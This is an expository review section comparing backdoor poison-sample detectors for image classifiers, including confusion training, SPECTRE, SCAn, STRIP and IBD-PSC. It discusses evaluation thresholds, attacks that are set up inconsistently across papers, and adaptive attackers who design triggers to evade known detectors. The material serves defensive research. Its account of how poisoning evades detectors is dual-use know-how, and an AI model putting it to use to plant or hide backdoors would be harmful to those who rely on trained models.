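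## The confusion-training tests: judging filters across many attacks

Most of the experiments described so far tested a filter against one attack or a few similar ones. A filter that does well in such a test can still miss a different attack completely, so researchers also need results from many attacks and a fair way to summarise them. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022, later revised) introduced a detector called confusion training and tested it alongside seven others. The tests used 11 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a set of 39,211 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

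### How confusion training works

Spectral signatures and many other detectors train a network on the poisoned data in the ordinary way, then search the result for signs of poison. The attacker largely determines how clear those signs are. Confusion training instead changes the training so that the network forgets ordinary images but keeps the backdoor.

It starts with a network already trained on the poisoned data. It then continues training on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data with its labels unchanged, and one from 2,000 trusted images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorise them. The mislabelled batch has much more weight:

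combined loss = (loss on suspect batch + 19 × loss on mislabelled batch) / 20

After this, the network no longer recognises most birds or trucks. But the trusted images contain no trigger, so they don't contradict what the network learned about the trigger. The method flags training images whose given label the network still predicts, though only in classes that seem to contain two distinct groups of images.

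Qi and colleagues run six rounds of this. After each of the first five, they keep only the images with the lowest loss for the next round, and the last round uses 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. If an attacker planted 150 poisons and all remained in that last round, the poison rate would have risen from 0.3% to 30%. The whole procedure took 150 minutes on one graphics card, about twice as long as spectral signatures.

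### The main results

For each attack, the researchers chose the lowest poison rate at which it still worked well. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.3% for eight of the 11 attacks and 2% to 5% for the others. They ran each test three times, deleted the flagged images and retrained a ResNet-18 network from scratch.

In the confusion-training tests, a detector succeeded against an attack if it found more than 80% of the poison, and a defence succeeded if the attack success rate was below 20% after retraining. The table shows how confusion training and four of its rivals did by these criteria. SCAn tests whether the features of a class look like a mixture of two groups, and Frequency looks for traces of a trigger in the image itself.

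| Detector | Average detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Average detection rate, GTSRB | Lowest detection rate | Detection passes (of 20) | ASR passes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 99% | 99% | 94.2% | 20 | 20 |
| SPECTRE | 95% | 48% | 0% | 14 | 15 |
| SCAn | 70% | 70% | 0% | 13 | 13 |
| Frequency | 78% | 81% | 6.1% | 12 | 11 |
| Spectral signatures | 63% | 78% | 1.1% | 10 | 11 |

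Confusion training reduced the attack success rate to below 4% in every test. SPECTRE and spectral signatures did worse even though Qi and colleagues gave them the true number of poisoned samples.

The method also worked on ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs, and on a malware-detection set of 600,000 files. But when the researchers replaced the ResNet-18 network with VGG16 or DenseNet121, the method's results varied widely and it often failed. They attribute this to these networks being harder to train.

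### What the pass marks allow

As in the speech section, a fixed detection rate leaves more poison when the attacker plants more. On CIFAR-10, the 80% mark works out as follows:

| Poison rate | Poisons planted | Left at a detection rate of 80% | Detection rate needed to leave 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 30 | 80% |
| 1% | 500 | 100 | 94% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 500 | 98.8% |
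| 10% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 99.4% |

A detector that leaves 30 poisoned samples and one that leaves 1,000 can both be borderline passes, although the second is much more likely to leave a working backdoor. Qi and colleagues did vary the poison rate across this range. Confusion training usually found nearly all the poisoned samples, but it found a smaller share at a 0.1% poison rate in four of the 11 attacks. In one of those four, Adap-Patch, it also found a smaller share at high rates. At 0.1%, a lower detection rate may do no harm because so few poisoned samples are left.

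But Blend, which lays a faint second picture over the whole image, can work with very few poisoned images. The next table shows the results on GTSRB, where a 1% poison rate means about 392 images.

| Detector | Detection rate | Poisons left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 93.6% | about 25 | 75.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.7% | about 25 | 72.9% |
| SCAn | 95.5% | about 18 | 37.0% |
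| Activation clustering | 95.6% | about 17 | 71.8% |
| SPECTRE | 98.7% | about 5 | 14.6% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 0 | 1.4% |

All six pass as detectors, but the first four fail as defences. SCAn and activation clustering found almost the same share of the poison, yet ASR was nearly twice as high after activation clustering. The two methods may have missed different images, or the gap may come from variation between retrained networks, since ASR after SCAn had a standard deviation of 18 points over the three runs.

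WaNet, which slightly warps images, needs far more poisoned images to work. On CIFAR-10, SCAn missed about 300 of WaNet's 2,500 poisoned images, yet ASR after retraining was only 2.0%. The 80% mark is therefore too lenient for Blend and stricter than necessary for WaNet.

The two pass marks usually agree, differing in about ten of 140 tests of the rival detectors. Every detector that passed on detection but failed on ASR did so against Blend, so a benchmark without that attack would have made the 80% detection mark seem much more reliable.

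The 20% mark for ASR doesn't account for the error rate of a network trained on clean data, and a filter can pass while the attack still works on nearly one image in five. The mark also applies to the average of three runs. SPECTRE passed against Blend on GTSRB with an average of 14.6% and a standard deviation of 11.7 points. Three results with that average can't vary so much if all of them are below 20%, so at least one run must have failed.

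Neither mark measures how much clean data a filter deletes. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures passed both by deleting about half of the training set, including 48% of the clean images, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. When Qi and colleagues reduced the trusted set to 250 images, confusion training still passed both marks in all 11 CIFAR-10 tests, but the share of clean images it deleted against Adap-Blend rose from 3.5% (roughly 1,700 images) to 21.4% (roughly 10,700). Clean accuracy stayed above 91%, so the loss was tolerable here.

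### Averages, pass counts and worst cases

Of the four rivals in the first table, Frequency has the highest average detection rate over all 20 tests, at 79% compared with 74% for SPECTRE, but SPECTRE passes more tests on both marks.

SPECTRE found 74% of the poison on average, but that average is a poor guide to how much the method will find in a given attack. SPECTRE found at least 77% of the poison in every CIFAR-10 test and none in four of the nine GTSRB tests.

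A count of passes doesn't show how narrowly a detector passed or failed. Frequency passed one CIFAR-10 test with 80.3% and failed a GTSRB test with 79.7%, and that failure counts the same as SPECTRE's scores of zero. The count also leaves out false positives, which were around 34% for Frequency on GTSRB even when the data contained no poison.

The worst case shows that a detector can fail, but not how often. SPECTRE and SCAn both have a worst case of 0%, although SPECTRE found far more poison on CIFAR-10. Adding attacks can only lower the worst case, so it isn't fair to compare worst cases from papers that test different attacks.

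Averages and pass counts also depend on which attacks are included. SCAn found none of the poison in three of the CIFAR-10 attacks (TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend). Without those three, its average on that dataset would be 96% instead of 70%, and it would pass all eight remaining tests.

Another detector shows how a single attack can decide a comparison. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) improves a method called scaled prediction consistency. The original method multiplies an image's pixel values by numbers from 2 to 12 and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. The prediction often stays the same for a poisoned image because the network responds strongly to the trigger. But scaling can erase a trigger, and some clean images keep their predictions too. The improved version learns a mask that isolates the effective part of the trigger before scaling.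 It needs no clean reference set and has a built-in cut-off.

On eight CIFAR-10 attacks, this method had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.846 for STRIP, an older detector. STRIP was better against six of the eight. Its average was lower because its AUROC against Adap-Blend was 0.138, far worse than chance, while the new method's was 0.905. Over the other seven attacks, STRIP averaged 0.947 and the new method 0.893.

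Both averages are correct. The new method is the better choice for someone who expects Adap-Blend or a similar attack, while STRIP is better if only the older attacks are expected and the clean images it requires are available. An average over attacks estimates future performance only if future attackers use those attacks in the same proportions, which nobody can know. The results for each attack should therefore appear beside any summary.

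A filter that does well on every attack it was tested on can still fail on another. Confusion training found at least 94% of the poison in each of the 20 original tests, but when Yang and colleagues tested it in 2026 on BPP, an attack missing from those tests, it found none (see the first section). The cause may be the attack itself or different detector settings.

### Detection without retraining

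Pal and colleagues also deleted the flagged images and retrained the network. They used a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows six of the nine cases, including two from Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, which are smaller datasets derived from ImageNet.

| Attack and dataset | Detection rate | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a small patch), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Trojan, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
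| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 100% | 3.9% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 98.5% | 32.9% |
| Blend, Tiny ImageNet | 97.9% | 99.8% | 32.4% |
| Blend, ImageNet200 | 93.5% | 99.6% | 89.3% |

The paper says ASR fell below 0.52% for most attacks, but it was at or below that figure in only four of the nine cases. All nine would meet Qi and colleagues' threshold for detection, but three would fail their threshold for ASR.

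The WaNet result averages very different runs. Its standard deviation was 46.6 points, which fits one run with an ASR of about 99% and two near zero. The detection rates fit the same pattern, with nearly all the poison found in two runs and about 64% in the third. If so, the method worked in two runs and failed in one, and no run had an ASR near the 33% average.

Pal and colleagues reply that they don't recommend retraining. They aim to identify poisoned images, which users can then use in other ways, such as unlearning, where further training makes the network forget what it learned from them. This is reasonable, because deletion works only if the filter misses very little, whereas unlearning might remove a backdoor using just some of the poisoned images, since they share a trigger.

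Results from Qi and colleagues give this some support. One of the defences they tested, ABL, isolates a small set of suspicious images and makes the model unlearn them. Against the Blend attack on GTSRB, it isolated 0.5% of the training set, which could have contained at most half of the poison. It still reduced ASR to 14.6%, whereas four of the detectors deleted over 93% of the poison and left ASR between 37% and 75%. However, clean accuracy fell by about six points, and on CIFAR-10 ABL left ASR at 20% or higher in seven of 11 attacks.

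Unlearning also acts on any clean images that were flagged. In the CIFAR-10 cases, Pal and colleagues' method flagged 10 to 16% of the clean images, so roughly half of the flagged images were clean. Deleting all the flagged images lowered clean accuracy by six to nine points. Unlearning might reduce it by more or less than that, but Pal and colleagues did not test unlearning, so their high detection rates are evidence only about how well the method flags corrupted images.

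Flags can also be useful without any change to the model. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) checks images as they reach a finished network. The method makes several copies of the network and multiplies some of the internal parameters in each copy by 1.5. The copies lose confidence on ordinary images but remain confident on images with the trigger, so the method rejects an image if their average confidence in the original network's prediction is above 90%.

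The important errors for such a filter are accepting triggered images and rejecting ordinary ones. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC had a high AUROC of 0.984, but it rejected 69.2% of ordinary images from the attacker's target class, compared with 8.2% of those from other classes. If the ten classes were equally common, the overall rejection rate for ordinary images would be about 14%, which would largely hide the much higher rate in the target class.

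Hou and colleagues also used IBD-PSC to clean training sets poisoned by three attacks. It found all the poisoned samples with almost no false positives, and ASR was below 0.5% after retraining. This test covered far fewer attacks than their test on incoming images, which used 13.

### Attacks that share a name

All three papers tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. STRIP lays other images over a suspect image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It detected BadNet well in all three papers, but their results for Blend and WaNet differed greatly.

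| Attack | AUROC, Pal and colleagues | AUROC, Hou and colleagues | Poison found, Qi and colleagues | Clean images flagged, Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1.000 | 0.931 | 100% | 10.1% |
| Blend | 0.996 | 0.453 | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| WaNet | 0.896 | 0.469 | 4.3% | 9.7% |

By the first column, STRIP is a good detector of WaNet. By the others, it is slightly worse than chance.

Papers set up the WaNet attack differently. Qi and colleagues warped 5% of the images and gave them the attacker's label, and warped another 10% without changing their labels. Pal and colleagues poisoned 10%, and say they made a few changes to ensure that the attack worked in their setup. They also trained without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that usually help a network generalise, because augmentation can weaken an attack. Hou and colleagues also poisoned 10%, but they used augmentation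 and treated WaNet as an attack in which the attacker controls the training process as well as the data.

Any of these choices could affect STRIP, since a trigger the network has learned more strongly should survive more interference from other images. STRIP's implementation may also differ between the papers, and Hou and colleagues used it on incoming images instead of training data. The published settings narrow the possible causes but don't show which one is responsible.

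This matters most when a paper reports that a rival method failed, because readers can't tell whether the rival has a weakness or just faced a harder version of the attack. To let others check, researchers need to publish the trigger, its strength, the poison rate, the target class, any extra images that carry the trigger, the training settings and the ASR without a defence. It also helps to run each rival once with the settings from its original paper. If the rival matches its old result with those settings but not with the new ones, the change in settings caused the failure.

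### Attackers who know the defence

Most published attacks are older than the detectors researchers test on them, so the attacks' designers could not have planned for those detectors. But a real attacker may have read about the defence. Every detector relies on some difference between poisoned and clean data, and an attacker who knows the difference can try to make it smaller. The attacker can also test the attack on a private copy of the defence, whereas the defender has to choose a method before seeing the attack.

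On CIFAR-10, SCAn found at least 87% of the poison in each of eight attacks and none in the other three. Those three were designed to evade detectors that, like SCAn, expect poisoned and clean images to form separate groups in a network's features. One of them, TaCT, failed on GTSRB, where SCAn found all of its poison.

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend tested confusion training less directly than they tested SCAn, because confusion training does not depend mainly on separate groups. Four of its developers had also helped create those two attacks. For a more direct test, the developers chose two further attacks that seemed likely to challenge the method's assumptions, each with a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10. Confusion training found 86.6% and 83.6% of the poison, less than in any of the main tests, and ASR after retraining was 5.7% and 7.2%. Both results still pass, but the developers acknowledge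 that the method comes with no guarantee and that stronger attacks may follow.

Pal and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of their detector, including a mask it had learned. The attacker designed a trigger that evaded that mask, but the detector learned a new one when run on a newly trained network. Its average AUROC was 0.955. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.333 over three runs, which must be an error, since three AUROCs with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 0.08. The experiment shows that this attempt failed, but a more persistent attacker might have practised against many masks.

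Hou and colleagues also let the attacker control the network's training. They tested three attacks at four settings each. IBD-PSC's AUROC averaged 0.964 over the 12 results, but it was only 0.819 against WaNet at one setting, down from 0.984 when the attacker did not know about the defence. The attacker would choose that setting, so the lowest result is more relevant here than the average, though settings the researchers did not try could give a lower one.
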